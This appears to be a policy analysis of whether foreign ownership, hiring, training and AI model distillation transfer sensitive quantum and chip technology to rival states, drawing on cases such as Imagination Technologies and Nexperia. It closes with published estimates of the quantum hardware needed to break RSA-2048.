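Because the deal concerned an asset, the university did not have to notify the government of it, as Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) points out. Manchester referred it voluntarily and accepted the decision. Officials might have found out about the licence another way, but by then the company might already have had the designs.

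Six months later, the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) changed the order. It kept the ban on the licence and clarified what the university had to do about its employees. The order had been made against one Chinese company, but it now also set rules for how the British laboratory could share its own invention, allowing this in certain circumstances if the minister agreed. The government gave no examples, but the change suggests that the first version had left the researchers unsure whom they could work with.

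The order could not withdraw the papers that the Manchester group had already published, but it kept Infinite Vision from getting unpublished designs, help from the inventors and the legal right to sell products. A manufacturer needs all of these more than a journal article. That makes the order easier to defend than a ban on joint research would be. The university could still publish, though it lost a customer and presumably some income.

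### Liverpool's joint institute

The University of Liverpool and Pinggao Group, a Chinese state-owned maker of electrical switchgear, planned a joint research institute to study renewable energy, power switching, energy storage and ways to reduce emissions from the electricity grid. The university notified the government, as its *National Security & Investment Act* page confirms.

A minister approved the institute on 20 June 2024, subject to conditions. The UK government's *Joint venture between the University of Liverpool and Pinggao Group Ltd* identifies the risk as the institute's location, which could have made it easier to reach sensitive research elsewhere in the university. For example, a visitor with a pass for an energy laboratory might also be able to enter the building next door or log in to a shared computer system. Officials were less concerned about research on the electricity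 grid.

The university therefore had to set up an "Insider Threat Stakeholder Group", chaired by someone with British security clearance. It would protect the university's wider research and control the institute staff's access to buildings and computer systems, as well as their visitors, some of their purchases and their bids for further research. The institute could not open until the minister had approved the group's terms of reference.

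Pinggao told officials that the project would not go ahead, and the government revoked the order because there was no longer a deal to regulate. The UK government's revocation notice gives no reason for Pinggao's decision. The conditions may have deterred the company, or it may have changed its plans for commercial reasons.

Liverpool's conditions are a better model for joint research than Manchester's ban, at least when the research itself is harmless. They would have let the two sides study power grids together while keeping Pinggao's staff away from everything else. But the conditions would have required vetted staff and continual checks, which a large university can afford more easily than a small research institute. In both cases the government relied on the university to notify it voluntarily. Fewer universities will do so if they conclude that it leads mostly to delay and refusal.

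### Pan Jianwei and the European laboratories

Supporters of tighter rules can point to a much more important case, in which nobody licensed a patent or bought a share. In 1996 Pan Jianwei, a Chinese physicist, joined Anton Zeilinger's group in Innsbruck, Austria. The next year he co-authored a paper on a famous experiment in quantum teleportation, which transfers the state of one particle to another without sending the particle itself. He completed his doctorate at the University of Vienna in 1999.

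Pan began building a laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, in 2001. From 2003 he also led a group at Heidelberg University in Germany, funded partly by European and German research grants. Chinese students and young researchers trained there and in other European laboratories. Lu Chaoyang, for example, earned his doctorate at Cambridge and later helped lead Pan's work on quantum computers that use light. Pan moved back to Hefei in 2008, and many of the people he had trained or recruited in Europe joined him.

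Their later work put China ahead in quantum communication. In 2016 China launched Micius, the first satellite built for quantum experiments. Pan's team used it to send linked pairs of light particles to ground stations 1,200 kilometres apart, and helped build a secure line of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai. QuantumCTek, a company that grew out of the Hefei laboratory, sells equipment for such networks. In November 2021 the US government restricted exports to the company and to a national laboratory in Hefei because it believed they were acquiring American goods for military use.

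From a security official's point of view, Europe helped to train the people who built a communications network that European intelligence services may now find harder to tap. No one had to steal anything, and each decision to admit a student or award a grant was reasonable by itself. Nobody in Vienna in 1996 could have known which skills would matter twenty years later. Much of the knowledge was practical, such as how to align delicate optical equipment or recognise a false signal. Students learn this by working beside experienced people, and a government cannot take it back when they go home.

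The exchange benefited both sides. Pan did some of his most important early work for an Austrian group, and Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments that included their joint work. Heidelberg gained a productive group that studied how to store quantum information in clouds of cold atoms. China's Micius satellite also gave Austrian scientists an experiment they could not have done alone. Zeilinger had wanted to test quantum communication from space and had sought European support, but China launched a satellite first. In September 2017, the Chinese and Austrian academies of science used Micius to set up an encrypted video call between Beijing and Vienna.

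Still, China gained more strategically. Europe got papers, prestige and some years of good research, while China got a team that could build a national programme. Even in the joint video call, the Austrians had to trust the Chinese operator because the satellite handled the secret keys for both ends. They took part in a historic experiment but did not get a system of their own.

Defenders of openness can reply that European governments could read the same papers and employ many of the same people. They lost the lead in quantum satellites partly because China was willing to pay for one sooner. If Vienna had rejected Pan, he might have found a place in another country, and Austria would have lost his contribution. No one can say how much this would have delayed Micius. The case is good evidence that training abroad can speed up a rival's programme, but it does little to support investment screening,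 because no screening law would have applied to a student who joined a laboratory and later went home.

### How much people and papers cross borders

One celebrated group may not be typical, so broader figures are useful. WIRED counted the papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found that 141 of 5,290 were collaborations between researchers at American and Chinese institutions. That is just under 3%, about the same share as in 2024. Direct collaboration is uncommon, but it showed no sign of collapse between those two years. The count goes by institution, so it misses Chinese citizens who work in American laboratories.

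Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If the United States had refused to admit people like them, it would have lost many able researchers to stop a much smaller number from taking their skills home. The sample covers only successful researchers already in American jobs, so it excludes students who left straight after their degrees.

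China can also train excellent AI researchers without foreign help. A 2025 study from Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers credited on papers by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. American training may have mattered a great deal to some of DeepSeek's work, but the company did not depend on it for most of its researchers.

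These findings may not apply directly to quantum technology. AI researchers can learn a lot from papers, published models and rented computers, but people who build quantum hardware need months of practice with expensive equipment, so a place in a good foreign laboratory is probably worth more to them. The Bureau's figure for American quantum degrees shows how heavily the field depends on foreign students, but it includes students from every country and does not show how many stay.

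### Which rules keep researchers apart?

Scientists often complain about "security rules" in general. It helps to separate them, because a change to one would do nothing about the others.

| Event | Rules that mainly apply |
|---|---|
| A foreign graduate applies for a doctorate in a sensitive subject | Visas and, in Britain, a separate academic clearance |
| A researcher emails unpublished, controlled designs to a partner abroad | Export control |
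| A professor with a second post in China applies for a public grant | Research-security rules, which may require disclosure or bar the award |
| A foreign company acquires rights to research results, or shares in a spin-out | Investment screening |

Investment screening has fairly little effect on most scientists' work, because researchers who write a paper together do not usually acquire control of a business. A visa refusal, however, can prevent a collaboration. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's strategy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces.

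Fear of prosecution has probably also done more damage than investment rules. From 2018 to 2022 the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, under which it prosecuted several academics for failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 American scientists of Chinese descent, and 65% said they were worried about collaborating with China. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. But respondents were mainly concerned about investigations and hostility, which a faster CFIUS review would not affect.

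In Britain, too, there is little sign that screening has often interfered directly with quantum research. Quantum technology accounted for less than 5% of notifications in 2024–25, according to CMS, and the government made no final order in the sector until the one on Oxford Ionics in September 2025. These figures leave out partnerships that universities gave up before telling anyone, as well as time spent on legal advice, which is probably a greater burden on a professor with one small industrial sponsor than on an investment fund.

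### Possible compromises

Most people in this debate want to protect some technology without closing laboratories to foreigners. Ferrazzini calls for "selective cooperation", in which European countries compete in some areas of quantum technology and work together in others. Deciding where to compete and where to cooperate is difficult, and the main proposals do this in different ways.

#### Short, precise lists

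A government could restrict only specific products and designs, as the American export controls do with their thresholds for qubit counts and error rates. Researchers could then check whether the restrictions covered their work. The British and EU definitions of quantum technology are much broader, and a scientist may need legal advice to know where basic research ends and development begins.

A short list works badly for early research. Pan's most useful training came long before anyone had a product to list. Officials would also have to revise the thresholds often, and publishing a threshold shows rivals what level of performance a government considers important. A list that is too narrow will miss sensitive work, but each addition subjects more laboratories to the rules.

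#### Review when research becomes a business

Scientists could publish and recruit freely, and officials would review a deal only when someone wanted exclusive rights, a licence to manufacture or a stake in a spin-out. The Manchester case fits this approach quite well, because the government blocked a manufacturing licence without stopping the research. Universities would also find this approach easier to follow, since they already have offices that handle patents and licences.

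By that point, however, the people who understand the invention may have moved abroad. Companies can also secure their rights much earlier. In one of the British government's hypothetical examples, a company joins a research project in return for an option to license the results. Officials who reviewed the option at the start would have to judge an invention that did not yet exist, but if they waited until the company used it, the researchers might already have spent three years working with its engineers.

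#### Reporting instead of refusal

Other governments could copy the 2024 general licence. It preserves most of the benefit of foreign talent and is fairer than a ban would be to the many employees who pose no danger.

The Bureau learns who had access to a technology but not what they remember or copy. It also needs enough staff to read the reports and notice a worrying pattern. Employees may dislike being on a government list because of their nationality, and some may prefer to work in a country that does not keep one.

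#### Agreements among allies

Friendly countries could adopt the same export controls and then let technology move more freely among themselves. A 2024 exception to American export licensing already allows this for listed items. Several countries had introduced similar controls by then, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), and the Bureau hoped the exception would encourage more to follow. If Japan and the United States had the same controls, their laboratories could exchange equipment with less paperwork, and a rival could not avoid one country's controls simply by buying from the other.

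This would hurt countries outside the group. Malaysia is not a military rival of the United States, but its scientists could face longer waits for equipment than their colleagues in Japan. They might accept Chinese equipment and partners instead, which would weaken the controls and leave the allies with fewer research partners. The group could reduce this risk by admitting any country that adopted adequate controls, but a government with a handful of quantum researchers may not have the officials to run them.

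## Does ownership transfer technology that rivals could not get otherwise?

An investor tied to a rival state may well learn secrets from a company it partly owns, but blocking the investment achieves little if the rival can get the same knowledge from a journal article or a former employee. Judging what ownership adds therefore requires comparing what the buyer gained with what it would probably have had anyway.

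Suppose a rival state wants control electronics as good as Larkfield's and would need five years to develop them by itself. If it took Larkfield's products apart and hired two of the company's engineers, it might need three years. If Orsino bought the company on the rival's behalf, it might need one. Of the four years saved, the purchase would account for only two, because the rival could have saved the other two without buying the company.

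Nobody can observe what would have happened without a deal, so estimates of what ownership transfers always involve some guesswork. The best public evidence comes from three chip companies whose owners, or would-be owners, had ties to China. None is a quantum firm, but they depend on similar skills in designing and making chips.

### Lattice Semiconductor

Lattice, an American company, makes chips that customers can reprogram. In 2017 Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm with money from the Chinese state, tried to buy it for $1.3 billion, and President Trump blocked the deal that September. The Treasury gave four reasons: the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's support for the purchase, the integrity of the chip supply chain, and the US government's use of Lattice products.

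The source of the money is well established, but the deal failed, so nobody could test the prediction that a Chinese owner would transfer Lattice's technology. Chinese companies could already buy many of Lattice's chips and study them. As owner, Canyon Bridge could also have gained access to the design files, the plans for future products and the engineers who understood both, which makes Lattice a good example of what officials feared.

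### Imagination Technologies

Later in 2017, Canyon Bridge bought Imagination Technologies, a British company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs) and licenses the designs to other firms. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) described them as the backbone of machine learning. The NSI Act did not yet exist, and the British government let the purchase go ahead.

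Ron Black, who later ran Imagination, told a committee of British MPs in May 2026 that Canyon Bridge had essentially one investor, the state-owned China Reform, and had made one investment, Imagination (transcript in Beyond the Vote, *Committee oral evidence · 19 May 2026 · HC 124*, 2026). He said one of Canyon Bridge's partners had assured him that China Reform was passive, but that China Reform stopped paying Canyon Bridge's management fees when it wanted something changed.

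He also described a meeting with China Reform at a teahouse in Beijing. He said its representatives asked him to work for them directly and "transfer the technology and the knowledge from the brains of the British engineers" to Chinese engineers, then lay off the British ones. He refused.

#### What the tribunal found

An employment tribunal ruled in December 2024 that Imagination had unfairly dismissed Black. Lennox (2024), in *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal*, reported that he had warned about the risks of moving the company's headquarters to China in return for investment. In 2026 the tribunal awarded him about $2 million. In its reasons, *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2026), the tribunal confirmed that his whistleblowing was the main cause of the dismissal, but judged him 20% to blame. It also concluded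 that the chairman had gone along with the other directors partly because of pressure from China Reform.

The tribunal's conclusion is good evidence that a limited partner can influence a company, at least when that partner supplies nearly all of a fund's money. It does not show that technology went to China. The tribunal was deciding how much compensation a dismissed executive should receive, and its reasons on compensation contain no finding about whether technology was transferred.

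#### The licences to Chinese companies

The claim that technology did go to China comes mainly from UK-China Transparency, a British research group. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*, the group accuses Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of helping transfer important GPU technology to Chinese companies that now compete with Imagination.

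Two whistleblowers allege in Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China* that Imagination's licences to the Chinese chip designers Moore Threads and Biren included "knowledge transfer programmes". They believe these were so broad that the Chinese engineers could almost certainly reproduce all the technology. Imagination denies deliberately transferring its key technology to China.

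Even if the whistleblowers are right, ownership may not explain the transfer. Imagination's business is licensing designs, and Moore Threads could have asked for a licence whoever owned Imagination. But a licensor normally has reason not to teach customers everything, since they might stop paying and become competitors. An owner that wanted to build up China's chip industry might accept losing that business. Comparing these licences with those Imagination signed before 2017 would help test whether ownership mattered. If the earlier ones included just as much training, the change of owner probably made little difference.

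Hossein Yassaie, another former chief executive of Imagination, suggested in evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020) that such takeovers be judged by how many teams in the world could do the same work. He put Imagination among the few companies with know-how that rare. If fifty companies can design a particular chip, a buyer whose offer is refused can go to another, but if only three can, the purchase may give the buyer something it could not easily find elsewhere. Yassaie was also much less worried about a foreign owner that kept development in Britain than about one that moved it abroad.

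### Nexperia and Newport Wafer Fab

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers buy in enormous numbers. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. Most of these chips are old designs, so much of Nexperia's value comes from making them cheaply and reliably.

#### The sale of Newport Wafer Fab

In 2021 Nexperia took full ownership of Newport Wafer Fab, a large chip factory in Wales. In November 2022 the British government ordered it to sell at least 86% of the factory. The government was concerned about know-how that might result if the site resumed work on compound semiconductors, which combine several elements and outperform silicon in some demanding uses. It also feared that the site would give Nexperia access to expertise in nearby companies. In its published reasons, the government did not accuse Nexperia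 of having already taken any technology. Nexperia sold the factory to Vishay, an American company, in 2024.

Black, who was involved in an attempt to buy the factory, told MPs that he had foreseen trouble and that its chips "came back in missiles". He may be right, but a weapons maker can buy simple chips from a distributor, so their use in missiles would be weak evidence that ownership gave rivals technology they could not get otherwise.

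#### The Dutch intervention

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, of improperly transferring product assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the government believed the owner intended to move Nexperia's intellectual property from the Netherlands to China.

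China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which left carmakers unsure of their supplies for weeks. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with Chinese officials. He thought by then that Nexperia no longer showed the behaviour that had worried him, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch pause intervention at Nexperia after "constructive talks"* (2025). Most Dutch MPs later accepted his explanation that knowledge had been about to leak. That explanation may be right, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check which technology had moved or whether anyone in China used it.

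#### The court case

Some of Nexperia's directors began a separate case at the Enterprise Chamber, a Dutch court for company disputes. In October 2025 the chamber suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under a temporary administrator. In February 2026 it ordered an investigation. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the chamber found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and it saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. The chamber has not yet decided whether this amounted to mismanagement, and the summary does not mention any transfer of technology.

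The latest ruling came on 11 November 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court let its appointed officials look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. The court found that Wingtech's actions hindered Nexperia in using its intellectual property rights and restoring its supply chain, and called them an "abuse of law". Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal, and according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), it regards the ruling as an interim measure with no legal effect in China.

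The court-appointed officials say Wingtech and local managers have effectively separated Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries from the rest of the group. Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages, alleging that Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese subsidiaries built a separate supply chain in China that now competes with it. In Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), Wingtech dismisses these claims as unilateral assertions.

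#### What Wingtech gained by owning Nexperia

Formally, Nexperia's technology has stayed in the Netherlands. The Dutch company is the registered owner of the group's patents, including those for manufacturing methods, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November a court in The Hague barred the main Chinese subsidiary from using a Chinese judgment in the EU to limit Nexperia's ability to enforce its rights.

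Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries have factories, machines and trained staff. If the officials' account is right, Wingtech can run this business without the Dutch managers. A competitor could have read Nexperia's patents or hired a few of its engineers, but it could hardly have taken over working factories and their customers. Those factories and customers are the clearest thing Wingtech gained from ownership, although gaining them is different from learning a secret. Nexperia already had a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, before Wingtech bought the company, and many of the workers there would have had the necessary skills under any owner.

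It is harder to tell whether the Chinese business also gained the skills used in Nexperia's European factories. Nexperia makes many of its wafers, the thin discs of silicon that hold unfinished chips, in Germany and Britain, and has traditionally sent many of them to Asia for cutting and packaging. Wingtech may have obtained valuable know-how if the Chinese subsidiaries now use wafers made with Nexperia's own methods, but it may have needed no European technology if they buy standard wafers from Chinese suppliers.

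### Has an investor ever leaked quantum technology?

There is no well-known public case in which an investor in a quantum company passed the company's technology to a rival state. Supporters of open investment can reasonably cite this when officials call the danger obvious, but it is fairly weak evidence that no leaks have happened.

One reason is secrecy. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and companies have little reason to announce a leak, since it would alarm customers and make it harder to raise money. Black told MPs that a confidentiality agreement had prevented him from saying all he knew, and that he sued mainly to put the information on the record. Much less about Imagination would be public if its chief executive had not been willing to go to court.

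Leaks can also be hard to notice. If an investor told a Chinese laboratory which of Larkfield's designs had failed, investigators would have no stolen file to find, and even Larkfield might never suspect a leak.

Takeovers of quantum companies are also rare, and screening may have kept many Chinese investors away, so there have been few opportunities for ownership to transfer technology. The lack of known cases could mean that ownership is a poor way to get quantum technology, that governments have prevented such transfers, or that nobody has made the leaks public.

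### Other ways to get the technology

#### Hiring and theft

A rival can learn a great deal from a company's staff without owning any of its shares. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in an American court to a trade-secrets offence. Engineers it had hired from the Taiwanese operations of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had brought confidential files with them. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. In 2015 a different Chinese company had considered buying Micron for $23 billion. Hiring a few engineers cost much less, but they could bring only part of Micron's knowledge.

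Hiring a small quantum company's staff may transfer its technology almost as effectively as buying the company. If six people at Larkfield understand its best circuit, a rival could try to recruit all of them with generous pay. But some might refuse to move, and those who moved would have to rebuild their laboratory and find new suppliers. A buyer of the whole company could keep the team working with its usual equipment while people from the buyer's own laboratory learned beside them.

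#### Copying AI models through their outputs

Selling access to an AI model can let customers copy some of its abilities. In distillation, engineers put many questions to a strong model and train another model on its answers. The second model learns to imitate the first, although the engineers never see the first model's weights.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

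Sources disagree about the importance of distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several. Either way, investment screening cannot stop it, because the Chinese companies need only accounts with the American developers.

Ownership could still give a rival more than distillation does. An investor with access to an AI company's systems might copy the weights and get the whole model, or learn how its engineers chose the training data and which experiments failed. But if Chinese companies can already use distillation to imitate much of what a model does, a stake adds less than it first appears to.

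Renting time on a quantum computer reveals little about how to build one. The customer receives the answers to its calculations and may learn how often the qubits make errors, but not how to manufacture better ones. Buying a whole machine would teach a rival more, which is one reason export controls cover the hardware.

#### China's own research

China has achieved much of its progress in quantum technology without owning Western quantum companies. Vidal Bustamante and Burke judge that China leads in quantum communication and is close to the United States in computing and sensing. They attribute this to central planning and steady public investment, and add that China has the capacity to manufacture quantum systems in large numbers. Seskir and colleagues found 37 Chinese companies whose main business is quantum-computing hardware.

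In 2025 a team in Hefei published results from Zuchongzhi 3.0, a quantum computer with 105 superconducting qubits. Google's Willow chip, announced a few months earlier, also had 105 qubits, with somewhat lower error rates. The Chinese team built a similar machine without needing to buy a share of Google. It could read Google's papers, and some of China's leading quantum scientists had trained in Europe.

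Dilution refrigerators are a harder test, because it is much easier to learn the physics of cooling from papers than to learn how to build a refrigerator that runs for months without a fault. Chinese laboratories long relied on imports from companies such as Bluefors and Oxford Instruments, but Chinese companies, including Origin Quantum and QuantumCTek, now sell their own refrigerators. So a determined country can learn to make them without buying a foreign manufacturer, and export controls probably gave China a stronger reason to try.

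Ownership could still have helped. If a Chinese company had bought Oxford Nanoscience ten years ago, it would have acquired decades of service records, a list of reliable parts suppliers and a team that knew why earlier models had failed. It might have had a dependable product much sooner. Published cooling figures do not show how often a refrigerator breaks down, so it is hard to tell how much of that experience Chinese manufacturers still lack.

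### What ownership conveys best

A rival gains most from owning a firm when the firm's knowledge is spread among many people, machines and suppliers, because that knowledge is hard to collect piece by piece. It gains much less when the knowledge is written down or built into a product that anyone can buy. The table rates how much a controlling owner would gain beyond what other routes to the technology provide. A minority investor would usually gain less. The ratings are judgements based on a small number of cases.

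| What the rival wants | Best route without ownership | What control adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific principles | Papers, conferences and training | Very little |
| The abilities of an AI model on sale | Distillation | Some, especially if the owner can copy the weights |
| A particular design | Buying the product, a licence, hiring or theft | Some, especially for unreleased designs |
| Lessons from failed experiments | Hiring the people who did them | Quite a lot |
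| Reliable manufacturing | Years of practice, or hiring a large group | A great deal |
| A working team and its suppliers | Recruiting the team and starting again | A great deal |

These ratings support scrutinizing hostile takeovers of manufacturers and component suppliers more closely than small stakes in quantum software firms. But a small stake can transfer know-how if it lets the investor's engineers work in the firm's laboratory.

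Better evidence might come from Nexperia, where the court's investigators could establish whether and when files left Europe and whether the Chinese factories used them. Their report will not normally be public, but the court can let people inspect all or part of it.

Researchers could also match each American start-up that took Chinese venture money between 2015 and 2017 with a similar start-up that had no Chinese investor, then check whether Chinese competitors caught up faster with the first group in products, patents and hiring. The comparison would be imperfect because Chinese investors may have chosen technologies that China was already pursuing. But if competitors caught up equally fast with both groups, it would be much harder to argue that small stakes give a rival something it could not get elsewhere.

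## How soon, and how much, quantum firms matter to code-breaking, AI and computing

Suppose a foreign investor's access to Larkfield would save a rival state two years of work on quantum computers. If the rival could otherwise build a code-breaking machine in five years, those two years might matter a great deal, and a government could reasonably block the investment even if Larkfield then ran short of money. If the machine is twenty-five years away, the rival will probably learn the same things from papers and its own mistakes, while Larkfield could go bankrupt within a year without the investment.

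Researchers have a fairly precise idea of the quantum computer they would need for code-breaking, but it is still unclear whether one would help much with AI.

### How a quantum computer would break public-key encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers set up a private connection without having shared a secret beforehand. In RSA, one of the main systems, the public key contains a number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use this number to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the primes. In RSA-2048 the number has 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and an ordinary computer can't factor it in a reasonable time by any known method.

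Peter Shor, an American mathematician, published a quantum method in 1994. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, work through a small case, the number 77:

1. Choose a number, such as 18. Multiply it by itself repeatedly, and each time keep only the remainder after dividing by 77. The remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on, and reach 1 at the thirtieth power, after which they repeat.
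2. Halve the length of this pattern to get 15. The fifteenth power of 18 leaves a remainder of 43.
3. Take the numbers on either side of 43. The largest number that divides both 42 and 77 is 7, and the largest that divides both 44 and 77 is 11. These are the primes.

Some starting numbers fail. Starting with 15, for example, gives a pattern of length five, which does not halve evenly, so the attacker tries another number.

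An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the pattern, which is far too long when the number has 617 digits. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a huge range of powers in superposition, then applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes most wrong answers cancel out. Measuring the result gives a number from which an ordinary computer can usually work out the length.

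A variant of Shor's method also breaks Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key systems. The owner of a quantum computer able to run these attacks could read recorded traffic that relied on any of these systems. They could also forge digital signatures, for example to make a malicious software update look genuine. Shor's method does not break post-quantum cryptography, so the damage would depend on how many organisations had switched to it in time.

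### The shrinking estimate

Qubits are error-prone, so a long calculation needs logical qubits, each made of many physical ones. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a computer with 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million physical qubits, with a longer running time of less than a week. It assumed the same hardware, with one error in every thousand operations. Most of the saving in qubits came from approximate arithmetic, which cut the number of logical qubits from more than 6,000 to about 1,400, and from storing idle logical qubits more compactly.

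Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break encryption fell sharply in 2026, mainly because of new error-correcting codes. Older designs needed hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use codes that need only about three per logical qubit in the computer's memory. These codes require links between distant qubits, which are hard to make on a flat chip but easier with single atoms that engineers can move with beams of light. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes from the same family and puts the requirement at about 100,000 qubits.

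Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, base their estimate on cat qubits. These are superconducting circuits in which one of the two basic kinds of qubit error is rare, so error correction can focus mostly on the other.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Demanding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Millions of qubits working together |
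| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same, on a smaller scale |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 atoms | 97 days | A round of error checks every millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days | A cat qubit goes about 100 years between errors of the rarer kind |
| The same, with weaker qubits | About 45,000 cat qubits | At least 3.14 days | About one hour between such errors |

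Each design saves qubits by accepting a longer calculation or assuming better hardware, so these figures do not form a single line of progress. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even a two-month interval between the rarer errors, enough for a much easier calculation, is far longer than any measured so far. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) warns that ordinary computers may need 30 to 100 milliseconds to interpret each round of error checks in the compact codes, which would slow the attack considerably. Its design therefore uses several hundred thousand atoms.

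Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve encryption first because its keys are shorter. Cain and colleagues estimate that this would take about ten days with 26,000 atoms, and Pappalardo and colleagues estimate about an hour with fewer than 30,000 cat qubits. Both groups have a commercial interest in low estimates. Several of Cain's co-authors, for example, work for Oratomic, a company that wants to build such machines. But both groups published their methods, so other researchers can check them.

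Nearly all of this reduction came from published mathematics and engineering designs, which a rival state could read for free and no screening authority could have kept secret. Building tens of thousands of good qubits still takes a great deal of unpublished skill. As the estimates fall, hardware makers and their suppliers become more valuable to a rival, while governments have less reason to guard a company whose main asset is a quantum algorithm that others may soon publish.

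### The best machines of late 2026

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random calculations of increasing size on four leading machines and recorded the largest that each completed accurately enough to pass a fixed threshold.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Largest successful calculation, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
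| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Needed to break RSA-2048 in five days | Depends on the design | 250 million | 5,700 |

Google's and IBM's machines are already fast enough, but errors ruin their calculations far too early. Even Quantinuum's Helios would have to run a calculation more than 100,000 times larger. Many of Proctor's co-authors work for Quantinuum, whose machines did best, although Google staff ran the tests on Google's Willow chip.

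If the scores kept growing at their past rate, these companies would reach the necessary size between 2050 and 2070. That is probably too pessimistic, because the past rate predates error correction, which should allow much faster growth once it works well. Proctor and colleagues note that some plans for powerful machines in the early 2030s require progress about four times as fast as the past trend. They also project that a computer with up to 10,000 very good, fully connected qubits could handle about two million operations, less than a hundredth of the number needed to break RSA-2048.

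Error correction has improved quickly. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes a single logical qubit made on Helios from 73 physical ones, including those that check for errors. It failed about five times per million rounds of correction, which *"A new record in quantum error correction"* (Hughes, 2026) reported as the lowest rate yet. Each increase in the size of the code cut the failure rate about twelvefold, a good sign for larger machines. But the reported failure rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, and the logical qubit was only storing information. When Proctor and colleagues tested a simple error-corrected computer on Helios, it managed only 40 operations.

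Announcements of logical qubits need careful reading. In September 2026 the American company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code detects errors but does not correct them. A faulty run must therefore be discarded and restarted, which is tolerable for a short calculation but unworkable for one with hundreds of millions of steps.

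Neutral atoms may be easier to scale up. According to Cain and colleagues, by March 2026 researchers had performed error-corrected operations with up to about 500 atoms. They had also trapped 6,100 atoms, but could not yet control that many well enough to compute with them. The 102,000-atom design needs about 17 times as many atoms as have been trapped.

IBM (2026) expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that controls errors throughout a calculation, in 2029. The machine, Starling, should run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. The RSA-2048 attack needs about seven times as many. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is testing hardware from IBM and other companies to see whether anyone can build an industrially useful machine by 2033.

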